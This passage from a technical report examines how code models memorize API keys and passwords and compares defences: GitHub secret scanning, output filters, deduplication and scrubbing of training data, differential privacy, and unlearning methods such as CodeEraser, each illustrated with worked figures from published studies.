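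Cost then limited what GitHub could scan. The detector reads every branch's full history as well as new commits, so each new customer adds to the load. GitHub skipped images and any source file in a common programming language whose path contains "test", "mock" or "spec". As of October 2024, the detector also reported no more than 100 passwords per push and stopped reporting new ones in a file once users had marked five alerts there as false. These rules save money and spare developers some useless alerts, but the detector misses real passwords in test files.

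Before the general release, GitHub rescanned some of the repositories that had used the trial version. In some organizations false alarms fell by 94%, and the new version missed very few real passwords that the old one had found. Such a rescan can't count passwords that both versions missed. GitHub warns in *How to evaluate LLMs before production* that a model can score well on a clean benchmark and still struggle with real inputs, which are often ambiguous or lack context. GitHub reports that a newer classifier, which also takes context into account, cut the median scan time by 86%.

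People still have to handle the alerts that scanning produces. GitHub's own staff once had more than 20,000 open alerts across 15,000 repositories, which took nine months to clear. Blocking a push that contains a key avoids most of this work because the developer removes the key before it enters the repository's history.

### Scanning in the editor and in an agent's work

A local scanner can check code before a developer commits it. Huang and colleagues mention Git-secrets, a tool from Amazon's AWS Labs that blocks commits containing hard-coded credentials. Coding agents can run similar checks through GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools. In May 2026, GitHub made secret scanning through this server generally available for repositories with Secret Protection (GitHub, 2026). Developers and agents can use it to scan changes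 before committing them, under the same custom rules as the organization's push protection.

GitHub also scans the code that its own agent writes. The Copilot coding agent, now called the cloud agent, takes on a whole task and submits the result as a pull request, a proposed change for people to review. Since October 2025, GitHub has scanned the agent's new code for API keys, tokens and other secrets, according to its *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025). The scan is free and on by default, though GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026) explains that administrators can switch it off. If the scan finds a secret, the agent tries to remove it before finishing the pull request, and GitHub records the check in the session log.

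In June 2026, GitHub extended these checks to other companies' agents that work in GitHub repositories, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). GitHub did not need access to either company's weights or training data.

### Completions that nobody commits

Push protection and scans of commits and pull requests can't stop someone who is looking for keys from copying one out of a completion and closing the editor without saving the file. These checks protect a repository from new secrets, but they don't protect the owner of a memorized key from someone who reads it on the screen.

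Huang and colleagues propose scanning a model's output before the user sees it. The four filters that identified 2,702 plausible secrets in Copilot's suggestions would have removed all of them, including the 200 that matched public code, if they had checked each suggestion before Copilot displayed it. This holds only for the 18 types of secret in the study, but those include keys for Amazon, Google, Slack, Stripe and GitHub.

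In early 2023 GitHub announced a system that blocks insecure code as Copilot generates it and offers an alternative. GitHub named hard-coded credentials as one of the system's three target patterns. The system uses language models and can assess unfinished code, such as a suggestion that breaks off halfway through a line.

The announcement gives no detection rate, and later results suggest that the filter missed many secrets. Huang and colleagues tested Copilot in July 2023, some months after the announcement, and still obtained their 2,702 plausible secrets. Of Copilot's first suggestions for each gap, which users were most likely to see, 46% were plausible secrets, compared with 33% of all its suggestions. The filter may not have applied to the panel of alternative suggestions that the researchers used, and it may have improved since. But the announcement alone is poor evidence that Copilot's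 completions are free of secrets.

GitHub also filters some output from other companies' assistants. When an assistant works through the GitHub MCP server, GitHub blocks secrets in its responses and in actions such as opening an issue. This protection is on by default for public repositories. GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about private ones. The page on the server includes those with a paid security plan, but the general page on push protection lists only public repositories. A key that a model writes straight into an editor may never pass through the server.

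Huang and colleagues object to the running cost of output filters. A filter has to run on every query for as long as the tool is in use, whereas a developer cleans the data and retrains the model only once. For pattern and entropy checks the cost is probably small, because searching a few lines of text takes far less computing power than generating them with a large model. The objection is stronger if a second language model has to judge each completion, as in GitHub's password detector.

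False alarms should matter less for model output than for pushes, where they interrupt someone's work. If a filter wrongly blocks a completion, the user loses one suggestion, and the tool can insert a line that fetches the key at run time instead. A vendor can therefore set an output filter to block more readily than push protection does. The main exception is when a completion should repeat a key from the user's own open file, which the tool can detect by checking whether the key is in the prompt.

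Scanning commits also helps keep secrets out of completions, but only those of future models. A key that push protection keeps out of a public repository can't enter the next training corpus from there, which may partly explain why Niu and colleagues obtained few secrets from Codex. An output filter is the only kind of scan that protects a key already in a model's weights, and it doesn't help if people can download the model and run it without the filter, or if the key appears in an altered form.

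### What the public-code filter does

Copilot and CodeWhisperer also offered an optional filter for suggestions that match public code. Huang and colleagues left it off in their main experiment. The filter is meant to stop the tools from copying other people's programs, but it might also catch memorized keys, so the researchers repeated the test with it on.

| | Copilot, filter off | Copilot, filter on | CodeWhisperer, filter off | CodeWhisperer, filter on |
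|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible secrets | 2,702 | 1,396 | 129 | 130 |
| Share of all suggestions | 33% | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Share matching in original context | 4% | 2% | 9% | 9% |
| Share matching outside it | 4% | 3% | 5% | 5% |

The last two rows are shares of the plausible secrets. CodeWhisperer's results hardly changed. For Copilot, the researchers call the drop in memorized secrets small and conclude that the filter is not an effective defence.

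That description compares rates. The number of plausible secrets also fell by almost half, so the number of memorized ones fell much further than the rates suggest. Copilot produced 200 memorized secrets with the filter off. Huang and colleagues don't give the number with it on, but 5% of the 1,396 plausible secrets is about 70. Both percentages in that calculation are rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from 56 to 84. If it is about 70, the same 900 prompts produced roughly two thirds fewer memorized secrets with the filter on.

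The filter makes little difference to someone who already has a list of plausible strings from Copilot, since 5% of them are memorized instead of 7%. The number of leaked keys matters more to their owners, but 70 is still too many for an adequate defence. By a similar calculation, Copilot's total suggestions fell from 8,127 to about 4,800, so the filter also hid many that contained no secret.

The filter can miss a copied key because it compares the suggestion together with the code around it, about 150 characters in all, against public code on GitHub. A Fernmap key has 21 characters. If the model puts the first developer's key into a stranger's new program, the other 129 or so characters come from that program and match nothing on GitHub, so the passage as a whole looks new even though the key is an exact copy. The filter has a much better chance of catching the key in its original file,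 where the surrounding code matches too.

The estimated counts fit this explanation. Matches in the original context fell from 103 to about 28, a drop of 66% to 80% allowing for rounding. Matches outside it fell less, from 97 to about 42, a drop of 50% to 64%.

A filter for secrets would have to look up each key separately from the surrounding code. Huang and colleagues suspect that vendors use a crude matching method because searching gigabytes or terabytes of training data for every query would be too slow. A vendor could avoid that search for keys by scanning the training data once and storing a hash of every string in a known key format. Checking each key in a completion against those hashes would take a fraction of a second. The filter would block exact copies of memorized keys, whatever code surrounded them, and let invented keys through. It would do little for passwords, because they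 have no standard format to scan for.

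## The case for cleaning the training data

Cleaning the training data protects a key in every copy of the model, while an output filter protects it only in copies that run behind the filter. If the corpus builder removes the Fernmap key before training, the weights never store it, so nobody can extract it, even from a downloaded or fine-tuned version. The model could still copy the key from a prompt or a web page.

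Cleaning also takes little compute compared with training. BigCode, an open collaboration with more than 600 members, ran a trained detector over the 815 gigabytes of data for its code model StarCoder. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) reports that the detector needed 800 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Training the base model took 320,256 GPU-hours, so the search added about a quarter of one percent to the compute used.

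Corpus builders can clean training data by deduplication, which removes repeated text, or by scrubbing, which searches for secrets and deletes or replaces them. Most already deduplicate for other reasons.

### Why repetition matters

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and two more on deduplicated versions, then generated 100,000 passages from each without a prompt. They counted a token as memorized if it was part of a 50-token sequence that also appeared in the training data. After two passes through the data, 1.57% of the tokens from the original model were memorized, compared with 0.26% and 0.17% for the models trained on deduplicated data, which predicted new text at least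 as well.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that their models generated a passage that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. Doubling the number of passes through the data roughly tripled how often the models reproduced training text, regardless of how many copies a passage had.

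Kandpal and colleagues also tested two of Lee's models and found that the deduplicated one produced about 20 times less training text. For this test they counted only 400-character strings, because deduplication had left shorter repeats in place. A Fernmap key is 21 characters long, so the 20-fold drop is weak evidence about keys.

Later studies found that deduplication reduces memorization but doesn't eliminate it. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) suggests that any deduplication method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of data will miss some copies. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), the Pythia models trained on deduplicated data memorized only slightly less than the originals. The researchers suspect that training for one and a half passes over the deduplicated data offset some of the benefit.

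### How duplicate removal works

Lee and colleagues find exact copies by joining all the documents into one long sequence and sorting its suffixes alphabetically. A suffix is the text from some position to the end. The suffixes of "banana" sort into "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Sorting puts repeated text side by side, as with "ana" and "anana". They then scan the list for neighbours that share their first 50 tokens and remove the repeated passage from one of the documents.

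This method misses documents that differ by a word every line or two. MinHash finds many of those. It treats each document as a set of short overlapping runs, usually of five tokens, and estimates the Jaccard similarity of two sets A and B:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of runs they share divided by the number that occur in either. Comparing every pair in full would take too long. The program therefore converts the runs to numbers with hash functions and keeps only the smallest ones as the document's signature. Documents that share many runs tend to have similar signatures.

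The program divides each signature into r groups of b numbers and compares two documents further only if at least one whole group matches. For documents with similarity s, the probability of that is

P = 1 − (1 − sᵇ)ʳ.

Lee and colleagues used b = 20 and r = 450. With these values, a pair with a similarity of 0.8 has a 99.5% chance of further comparison, while a pair with a similarity of 0.5 has a chance of about 0.04%.

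Li and colleagues used MinHash to find near-duplicates among StarCoder's source files, with a similarity threshold of 0.7. They didn't have time to do the same for Git commits, which made up 64 gigabytes of the data. Each commit record contains the code from before and after a change, so the record of a commit that deletes a hard-coded key still includes the key. The detector did scan these records for secrets.

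Deduplication can also improve a code model. In *SantaCoder*, a report on BigCode's earlier and smaller model, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) found that stricter removal of near-duplicates raised performance on programming tests.

### One key in forty files

Suppose a consultancy uses the same Fernmap key for 40 clients, and each client's public configuration file contains this line:

```
maps_key = "fern_Q7XK2M9TVB4HZ83D"
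```

The files have nothing else in common. Each is 300 tokens long and contains 296 different five-token runs. If the line takes up 16 tokens, it accounts for 12 of those runs, so the similarity of any two files is

J = 12 / (296 + 296 − 12) ≈ 0.02.

MinHash keeps all 40 files because their similarity is far below the 0.7 threshold. The exact method keeps them too, because the shared text is 16 tokens long and the minimum is 50. The model is therefore trained on the key 40 times in each pass through the data.

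Lowering the minimum to 16 tokens would catch the line, but it would also remove import statements, licence phrases and other code that programs repeat for good reason. Even perfect deduplication would leave one copy of the key. Lee and colleagues themselves warn that deduplication is not enough to remove sensitive data such as bank passwords.

Near copies of the surrounding text make memorization more likely. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, inserted ten versions of each of 100 artificial passages, all 100 tokens long, into public-domain books and fine-tuned a model on the books. They measured how well the model's predictions separated the inserted passages from new ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

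| What the model saw | Score |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten versions, 32 tokens changed in each variant | 0.68 |
| Ten versions, 4 tokens changed in each variant | 0.87 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |

With four changes, the near copies had about 90% of the effect of exact ones. Spreading those changes evenly typically left the variants with no run of 50 tokens in common, so the exact method would have kept them. The experiment used ordinary prose and tested whether the model had seen a passage, not whether it could recite it. Because changing even one character of a key makes it a different key, the result matters for keys when the key stays the same and the code around it varies, as in projects built from one template.

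Choosing which files to include is a blunter way to reduce exposure. Li and colleagues cut StarCoder's training data in JSON, a format often used for configuration, from 338 gigabytes to 5.6, then weighted the remainder to count as one gigabyte. They wanted the model to learn the format without using compute to memorize the contents.

### How BigCode scrubbed its data

BigCode's first scrubbing pipeline, for SantaCoder, used detect-secrets, an open-source scanner based on patterns and entropy. Ben Allal and colleagues switched off its keyword rules, which flagged the word "password" instead of actual secrets, and filtered out matches that were readable text or hashes. To avoid damaging code, they left keys in place in any file that mentioned hashes on more than 2% of its lines.

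In a test on 400 files containing 34 keys, the pipeline had a precision (the share of flagged strings that were keys) of almost 80% and a recall (the share of keys that it flagged) of slightly above 50%. Passwords were left for later work.

BigCode trained its own detector for StarCoder. The project paid 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries to mark personal data and credentials in 12,000 files of about 50 lines each. It chose more than half of the files with scanners so that rare items such as keys would appear more often. The workers marked 22,950 items, mostly names and email addresses. Only 308 were keys and 598 were passwords.

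The labels also contained errors. In 300 files that the researchers checked, the workers had marked 91% of the keys, and 78% of the strings they marked as keys were correct. Both figures were close to 50% for secret IDs, so the researchers left that category out of the detector.

The detector is a small language model, with about 125 million parameters, that classifies each token using the text on both sides of it. Because 171 labelled keys were too few to train it well, the researchers had two other models label a further 18,000 files. They kept a key or password label from these models only if a word such as "key", "auth" or "pwd" appeared in the 100 characters before it. They trained the detector on the models' labels first and then on the human ones.

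| Secret | Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | Patterns and entropy | 4% | 49% | 7% |
| Keys | Trained on human labels | 60% | 53% | 57% |
| Keys | Trained on both sets of labels | 62% | 81% | 70% |
| Passwords | Trained on human labels | 59% | 97% | 73% |
| Passwords | Trained on both sets of labels | 71% | 96% | 82% |

F1 combines precision P and recall R into one score, 2PR / (P + R). *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) reports an F1 of 90% for the detector and describes all 22,950 labelled items as secrets. The detector scored above 90% on names, email addresses and IP addresses, but for credentials, the best version missed about one key in five, and more than a third of the strings it flagged as keys were not keys.

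The score for patterns and entropy shows that results from such tests may not hold on other files. A similar method had reached almost 80% precision on SantaCoder's 400 files, but on the new ones it raised about 27 false alarms for every real key. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to languages such as Go and C#, which were poorly represented when they evaluated the patterns. The trained detector might also do worse on files unlike those in its test.

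Before running the software on the whole corpus, the researchers set it to ignore detected keys that had fewer than nine characters or looked like readable text. These rules reduce false alarms but can discard real keys, so the final recall may have been below 81%.

The software then replaced each key with the word KEY in angle brackets, and each password with the word PASSWORD. In the Fernmap file, this removes only the key and leaves the variable name and quotation marks. A model trained on such files may learn to put a placeholder where a key belongs. Leon (2025) warns in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* that even dead keys in training data can teach a model to hard-code credentials, and learning to use placeholders would also help against this.

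### Newer pipelines and the keys that remain

BigCode reused this detector unchanged for its next model. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes removing keys and passwords from source code, pull requests, issues and Stack Overflow posts. The team removed keys but not passwords from software documentation and web pages about mathematics. Documentation often includes sample logins, most of them harmless, but a real password pasted into a setup guide would have stayed in the data.

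*CIDR* (2026), a paper on a dataset of industrial source code, describes a stricter procedure. Its pipeline uses the scanner gitleaks to search the current files and every version in the repository's history, across all branches. It replaces each secret with a mask that contains a short hash code. In code files, it searches only comments and quoted strings, so it can't damage function names. If the final check still detects a problem, the pipeline withholds the whole repository until someone investigates. A password that none of the detectors recognises can still pass this check.

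StarCoder 2 shows how much a detector can miss. Its makers had scrubbed its training data, yet it still produced the 311 real secrets that Nie and colleagues used to study token probabilities: 100 Google API keys, 100 Stripe test keys, 100 Tencent Cloud secret IDs and 11 Google client IDs. The detector's training had left out secret IDs, which may explain why some of these survived. Some of the 311 may have expired or never protected anything.

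A key that is repeated many times is also harder to scrub completely. Suppose the detector finds each of the 40 copies of the consultancy's key with probability 0.81, independently of the others. On average, 40 × 0.19 = 7.6 copies remain. The chance of removing all 40 is 0.81⁴⁰, or about 1 in 4,600.

Once the detector has found the key in one file, a second pass could use a simple text search to delete the same string everywhere else. The key would then survive only if the detector missed it in all 40 files. The misses are not really independent, because the line looks the same each time, but the second pass would still catch any copies that the detector missed because of the surrounding code. The builder would need to check strings that occur very often, since one false alarm could delete a harmless value from thousands of files. Li and colleagues do not describe such a pass.

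### Keys on ordinary web pages

Code models also learn from web text, so cleaning only the repositories misses any credentials in that text. Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes the secret scanner TruffleHog. He scanned the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train models on. He did not have access to DeepSeek's training data, although his title refers to it.

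The archive holds 400 terabytes from 2.67 billion pages. Leon found 11,908 live secrets, counting only those that a service accepted when TruffleHog tried them. They appeared on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in a thousand. Truffle Security sells secret detection, so it has an incentive to report high numbers, but a count of working secrets is harder to inflate than a count of strings that merely look like keys, which Leon says were far more numerous.

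The secrets fell into 219 types. Nearly 1,500 were keys for the email service Mailchimp, which developers had written into the HTML and JavaScript that a browser downloads. Crawlers and anyone who opens the page's source can read such a key.

Sixty-three percent of the live secrets appeared on more than one page. One key for WalkScore, a service that rates how walkable an address is, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Deduplication will leave many of those copies in place if the pages around them differ enough, as with the consultancy's 40 files.

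Leon's scan also shows that a corpus of this size is practical to search, since he used only 20 rented servers with 16 processors each. A developer who can afford to train on Common Crawl can afford to scan it for keys in known formats, and can remove them without first testing whether they work.

### Differential privacy

Deduplication and scrubbing can remove only what they detect. Differential privacy doesn't depend on detection, because it limits how much the model can learn from any single record, such as one file. At each training step, the software caps each record's effect on the weights and adds random noise.

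Formally, a training method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If a Fernmap key occurs in only one file, a model trained without that file has a chance of about 1 in 8 × 10²⁴ of producing the key in one attempt. With ε = 2, training with the file can raise this chance by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, so it remains negligible. The guarantee holds for any way of querying the model. It also covers passwords that no scanner would recognise, although a weak password remains easy to guess.

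Repetition weakens the guarantee because each further record multiplies the bound by e^ε. For a key in k files, the factor is e^(kε). With ε = 2 and 40 files, it is e⁸⁰, or about 5 × 10³⁴. Multiplying this by the chance of guessing the key gives a bound far above 1, which guarantees nothing. For a Fernmap key, the bound exceeds 1 from 29 files onwards. With ε = 0.5, the bound for 40 files would still be tiny, but training would need much more noise. Practical methods also allow a small extra probability of failure, so the true bounds are looser than these.

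A builder could restore the protection of differential privacy by treating all 40 files as one record, but would first have to know that they share a key. Treating each repository as one record would cover copies within a project but not copies spread among 40 clients. Differential privacy therefore protects secrets without a detector only when they occur in few records.

The method also makes the model less useful. Chu and colleagues say it keeps models from learning rare patterns and significantly reduces their performance, though they cite earlier work for this rather than a measurement on code models. For example, if only one project shows how to use an obscure library, the method limits what the model learns from that project just as it limits what the model learns about a key.

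### Retraining and side effects

Cleaning the training data doesn't help a model that has already memorized a key unless its developer retrains it on the cleaned data. Chu and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 to 1,800 GPU-days for retraining a language model, and StarCoder's base model took about 13,300. No developer will use that much compute just because one person has found an old key in the corpus.

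Developers train new models regularly, and each can use a cleaner corpus. BigCode let people ask to have their code removed from its dataset, and 44 had done so by the time it prepared StarCoder's data. Few owners of leaked keys are likely to ask, since many don't know they have leaked one. Older models also remain in use, and nobody can recall downloaded copies.

Scrubbing can also damage the data. At 62% precision, the detector replaces about six harmless strings for every ten real keys. Many of these harmless strings are probably hashes or other identifiers that a model doesn't need to learn, but a wrong replacement in a test or a lookup table makes the training example incorrect.

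Removing only some keys from the training data could even make the remaining ones easier to extract, because memorized keys that fit the same surrounding code seem to lower each other's probability. Suppose five keys fit one context equally well and the model gives each a probability of 0.2. If the builder deletes the files that contain four of them, the fifth key's probability could rise towards 1. If the builder instead replaces the four keys with a placeholder, the placeholder should get their combined probability of 0.8 and the fifth key should stay near 0.2. Nie and colleagues did not test this, but it is a reason to prefer placeholders to deleting whole files.

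## The case for unlearning secrets in a trained model

Unlearning changes a trained model's weights so that the model behaves as if it had not seen certain data. It offers a way to repair a model already in use when someone finds that it has memorized a key. Cleaning the corpus would help such a model only after costly retraining. Chu and colleagues used unlearning to remove 32 memorized samples at a time from a code model with seven billion parameters. Each group took about 25 minutes of GPU time, and the model's score on a programming test barely changed.

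Unlearning changes the model's weights, so it still works when people download the new version and run it without an output filter. Copies of the old version still contain the secret. Unlearning also doesn't require the secret to have a recognisable format. If someone reports that `rover-fern` is their leaked password, the developer can target that exact string, even though no pattern would flag it.

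Privacy law is another reason for unlearning, because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act let people ask a company to delete their personal data. If a model has already memorized the data, the developer needs a way to remove it from the model.

### Three ways to make a key less likely

Take the invented Fernmap line again:

```
maps_key = "fern_Q7XK2M9TVB4HZ83D"
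```

Suppose it splits into sixteen tokens, ten in the key and six around it: `maps`, `_key`, the equals sign, the two quotation marks and the line break. The model has memorized the line and gives each key token a probability of 0.95 and each of the others 0.80. The ordinary training loss for the line is then

L_LM = −(10 log 0.95 + 6 log 0.80) ≈ 0.51 + 1.34 = 1.85.

Training lowers this loss. Gradient ascent raises it, which amounts to minimizing

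L_GA = −L_LM = Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Applying gradient ascent to a whole file makes every token in it less likely. The model unlearns the key, but it also becomes less likely to write an equals sign after `maps_key` or to add the closing quotation mark.

At first, gradient ascent pushes harder on the surrounding code than on the key. A model computes a raw score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. For a token with probability p, the slope of log p with respect to that token's score is 1 − p. This is 0.05 for the key tokens and 0.20 for the punctuation and the variable name, so the initial push on the surrounding code is four times as strong. The difference shrinks as the probabilities fall, but log p has no lower limit, so the loss never reaches a minimum at which training would settle. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (Jiang, Dong and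 colleagues, 2025) warns that gradient ascent is unstable for this kind of reason and can make a model collapse.

Constrained ascent adds a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on a retain set, which contains code it should still handle as before. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far new probabilities Q depart from the original ones P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t)),

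with the sum running over the possible next tokens t. Suppose the retain set contains `if x is None`, and the original model gave `None` a probability of 0.90. If the changed model gives it 0.60, and all other tokens count as one alternative, the divergence is

0.90 log(0.90 / 0.60) + 0.10 log(0.10 / 0.40) ≈ 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226.

The full loss for a forget sample f and a retain sample r is

L_CU = L_GA(f) + λ[−KL(f) + α KL(r)],

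and Chu and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and α to 1. The minus sign rewards the model for moving away from its original predictions on the forget sample. If the probability of one Fernmap token falls from 0.95 to 0.50, the divergence is about 0.49 and lowers the loss by 0.049. The unwanted change to `None` adds 0.023. The constraint protects the retain set, but the loss still pushes down all sixteen tokens of the Fernmap line.

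CodeEraser, which Chu and colleagues presented at the software engineering conference ICSE 2026, treats the secret s and the surrounding code c differently:

L_SU = L_GA(s) + γ L_LM(c) + λ[−KL(s) + α KL(r)].

With the researchers' γ of 0.5, the first two terms for the Fernmap line are 10 log 0.95 ≈ −0.51 and 0.5 × 1.34 = 0.67. Minimizing their sum makes the ten key tokens less likely and the six tokens around them more likely. The model should still write `maps_key = "` and the closing quotation mark, but with something other than the key between them. In the researchers' example, a placeholder replaces the secret so that the rest of the code stays intact.

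| Method | Ten key tokens | Six tokens around the key | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Pushed down | Pushed down | No protection |
| Constrained ascent | Pushed down | Pushed down | Held near the original predictions |
| CodeEraser | Pushed down | Pushed up | Held near the original predictions |

The terms of these losses conflict, so the researchers alternate between passes over the forget set and the retain set.

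### What CodeEraser achieved

Chu and colleagues tested the methods on five models with 110 million to seven billion parameters. For each run, they randomly drew 32 of a model's strongly memorized samples and used 32 memorized but harmless samples as the retain set. They averaged the results of five runs.

The researchers measured memorization accuracy and extraction likelihood. To measure extraction likelihood, they had the model continue the text from different starting points without correcting its output. The score for a sequence length n is the share of n-token sequences in the model's continuation that also occur in the true text, averaged over the starting points. They counted the samples as forgotten once their average scores fell to those of unseen code.

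The results below are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model from Alibaba. HumanEval is a standard set of programming problems, and pass@1 is the share the model solves on its first attempt.

| | Before | Gradient ascent | Constrained ascent | CodeEraser | "Forgotten" at or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization accuracy | 96.26% | 24.15% | 16.63% | 8.49% | 40.99% |
| Extraction likelihood, n = 3 | 84.71% | 14.23% | 8.77% | 4.93% | 15.65% |
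| Extraction likelihood, n = 5 | 81.07% | 10.49% | 6.84% | 3.99% | 12.45% |
| Extraction likelihood, n = 10 | 75.15% | 8.24% | 5.48% | 3.68% | 8.82% |
| HumanEval pass@1 | 61.07% | 40.67% | 48.54% | 61.65% | |

The 93.89% reduction in memorization reported for the CodeEraser column is the average of four relative reductions, which range from 91% for memorization accuracy to 95% for the longest sequences. It is not the percentage of secrets that the method removed.

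Gradient ascent lowered the model's pass@1 score by a third, and constrained ascent lowered it by about a fifth. CodeEraser's gain of 0.58 points is too small to count as an improvement, but the model clearly kept its ability to solve these problems. The paper reports retained performance as 99.00% in one place and 99.99% in another, and the higher figure matches its test scores.

Qwen was also the most favourable case. With CodeEraser, pass@1 fell from 4.34% to 3.86% on CodeParrot and from 24.72% to 23.00% on CodeGen-2B. CodeEraser removed less memorized content than the other methods on both CodeGen models. On the smaller one, memorization accuracy ended at 45%, compared with 26% for gradient ascent and 19% for constrained ascent. Weaker unlearning may explain some of CodeEraser's advantage in programming scores on those models. It doesn't explain the result on Qwen, where CodeEraser removed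 more memorized content and reduced programming scores less.

The researchers also removed API and SSH keys separately from other data, and CodeParrot's programming score rose. They suggest that random keys are outliers that distract a model from more typical code. The evidence for this is weak, because CodeParrot solves so few problems that a small change in its answers can move the score.

### Cost and scale

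CodeEraser took about 1,500 seconds of GPU time to unlearn 32 samples from Qwen, or 47 seconds per sample. Memory use peaked at roughly 200 gigabytes across four GPUs. A company that trains code models has such hardware.

A tighter limit is the number of samples a model can forget before it gets worse at programming. Chu and colleagues tested groups of 8 to 512 samples on CodeParrot. Its programming scores held up for groups of up to 128 and fell noticeably at 256 and 512. The researchers give 10,000 samples as an example of a scale that remains difficult.

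Yet the study found that CodeParrot-small had memorized sensitive strings in 376,740 files, and 512 is about one in 740 of those. At Qwen's rate, removing all of them would take about 204 GPU-days. That is less than the 900 to 1,800 GPU-days the study cites for retraining, so compute alone doesn't rule it out. But it would also take nearly 3,000 groups of 128, and the study doesn't test how a model performs after repeated rounds of unlearning.

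A developer may not need to go that far, since many of those files contain only contact details. If a hundred people report their keys, the group sizes already tested are large enough. Unlearning looks practical for removing a list of known secrets but unproven as a way to clean a whole model.

### How forgotten is "forgotten"?

The threshold for memorization accuracy is each model's average on unseen code, which ranges from 41% to 54%. An unseen Fernmap key should score only about 11%. Qwen's average comes from short programming exercises instead of files in unfamiliar languages, but these exercises are also far more predictable than a random key.

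Suppose a model still predicts the underscore and three of the eight random pairs after unlearning. Its score of 4/9, or 44%, counts as forgotten for four of the five models, even though the model still predicts six of the sixteen random characters. CodeGen-350M passed with a similar average, 45.13% against a threshold of 48.79%. Its forget set also contained email addresses, which are easier to guess, so the average doesn't show how much of any key the model retained. Qwen's 8.49% is much closer to the score expected for strings the model had never seen.

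The test supplies the true tokens before each prediction, so even one miss shows that the model can't write the whole key in that context by always choosing its most likely token. The threshold is therefore stricter than necessary to show that a model has stopped reciting a key in the tested context, but too lenient to show that the weights no longer store it.

Memorization accuracy also depends only on the model's top prediction, so a true token that drops to second place counts as a miss, just like one that drops to ten-thousandth. The researchers also judge the group by its average, which can hide an intact secret, and for that secret's owner the unlearning has failed completely. A string that the model still reproduces perfectly has an extraction likelihood of 100%. Over 32 samples, Qwen's average of 3.99% for five-token sequences is high enough to include one such string, and CodeGen-350M's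 7.05% is high enough to include two. The averages don't show whether any survived.

*Selective Forgetting* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes versions of both measures that score only the sensitive part of a text, so the surrounding words don't affect the result. A random key still needs its own baseline. A tester could generate a few hundred new Fernmap keys, put each into the same configuration line and compare their probabilities with that of the real key. An unfamiliar pair of characters should have a probability of about 1 in 1,296. If the real key's pairs remain well above that, the model still stores something. If they are far below it, the ascent went too far, and the low probability itself suggests that someone tried to remove that key. Even a match with the new keys would not be conclusive, because *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* reports that fine-tuning often restores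 what a model seemed to have forgotten.

### Other unlearning studies on code models

In *Mitigating Sensitive Information Leakage in LLMs4Code through Machine Unlearning*, Gu, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on questions about 500 invented people. They used GPT-4 to turn the questions into code-completion tasks about details such as passwords, addresses and bank balances. They compared gradient ascent alone, with ordinary training on a retain set, and with a KL penalty. Five reviewers checked 500 outputs for sensitive details, and the leak rate is the share of these outputs that contained any.

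| Model | Measure | Before | Ascent | Ascent and retain-set training | Ascent and KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34B | Leak rate | 32.7% | 7.1% | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| CodeLlama-34B | Pass@1 | 75.8% | 73.4% | 74.6% | 72.0% |
| CodeQwen-7B | Leak rate | 23.3% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| CodeQwen-7B | Pass@1 | 71.1% | 65.0% | 67.6% | 69.8% |
| AIXCoder-7B | Leak rate | 23.2% | 15.9% | 13.1% | 10.4% |
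| AIXCoder-7B | Pass@1 | 60.0% | 58.5% | 57.0% | 55.0% |

Gradient ascent did far less damage in Gu and colleagues' experiment than in the CodeEraser experiment, probably in part because they stopped training when performance on the retain set worsened. They also accepted more remaining leakage than the owner of a live password would.

CodeQwen's rate of password leaks fell from 3.34% to 0.41% with gradient ascent, and to 0.23% when training on a retain set was added. The models most often avoided a leak by writing a variable name or an abbreviation instead of the private value, which is also what a programmer would want in place of a hard-coded key.

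Unlearning cut CodeLlama-7B's overall leak rate from 28.6% to 5.6%. The researchers warn that it also shifts leaks from the detail a prompt asks for to other details about the same person. These indirect leaks rose from 44% to 65% of all leaks, but fell from about 12.6% to 3.6% of outputs.

The study's main weakness is its baseline. Gu and colleagues describe it as the original models without unlearning, but the people are invented, so no model could have learned about them from public code. It is unclear how those models acquired the private details, or whether the prompts supplied some of them. The results are good evidence that unlearning changes how a model answers such prompts, but weaker evidence that it erases memorized credentials.

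Jiang and colleagues found much more damage when they made CodeLlama-7B forget 100 whole source files. Four existing methods reached about 90% on the researchers' measure of forgetting, but the model lost more than 60% of its programming ability. It refused to write code, repeated common tokens or produced broken syntax. One of these methods was negative preference optimization (NPO), which is meant to be gentler than plain ascent. It minimizes

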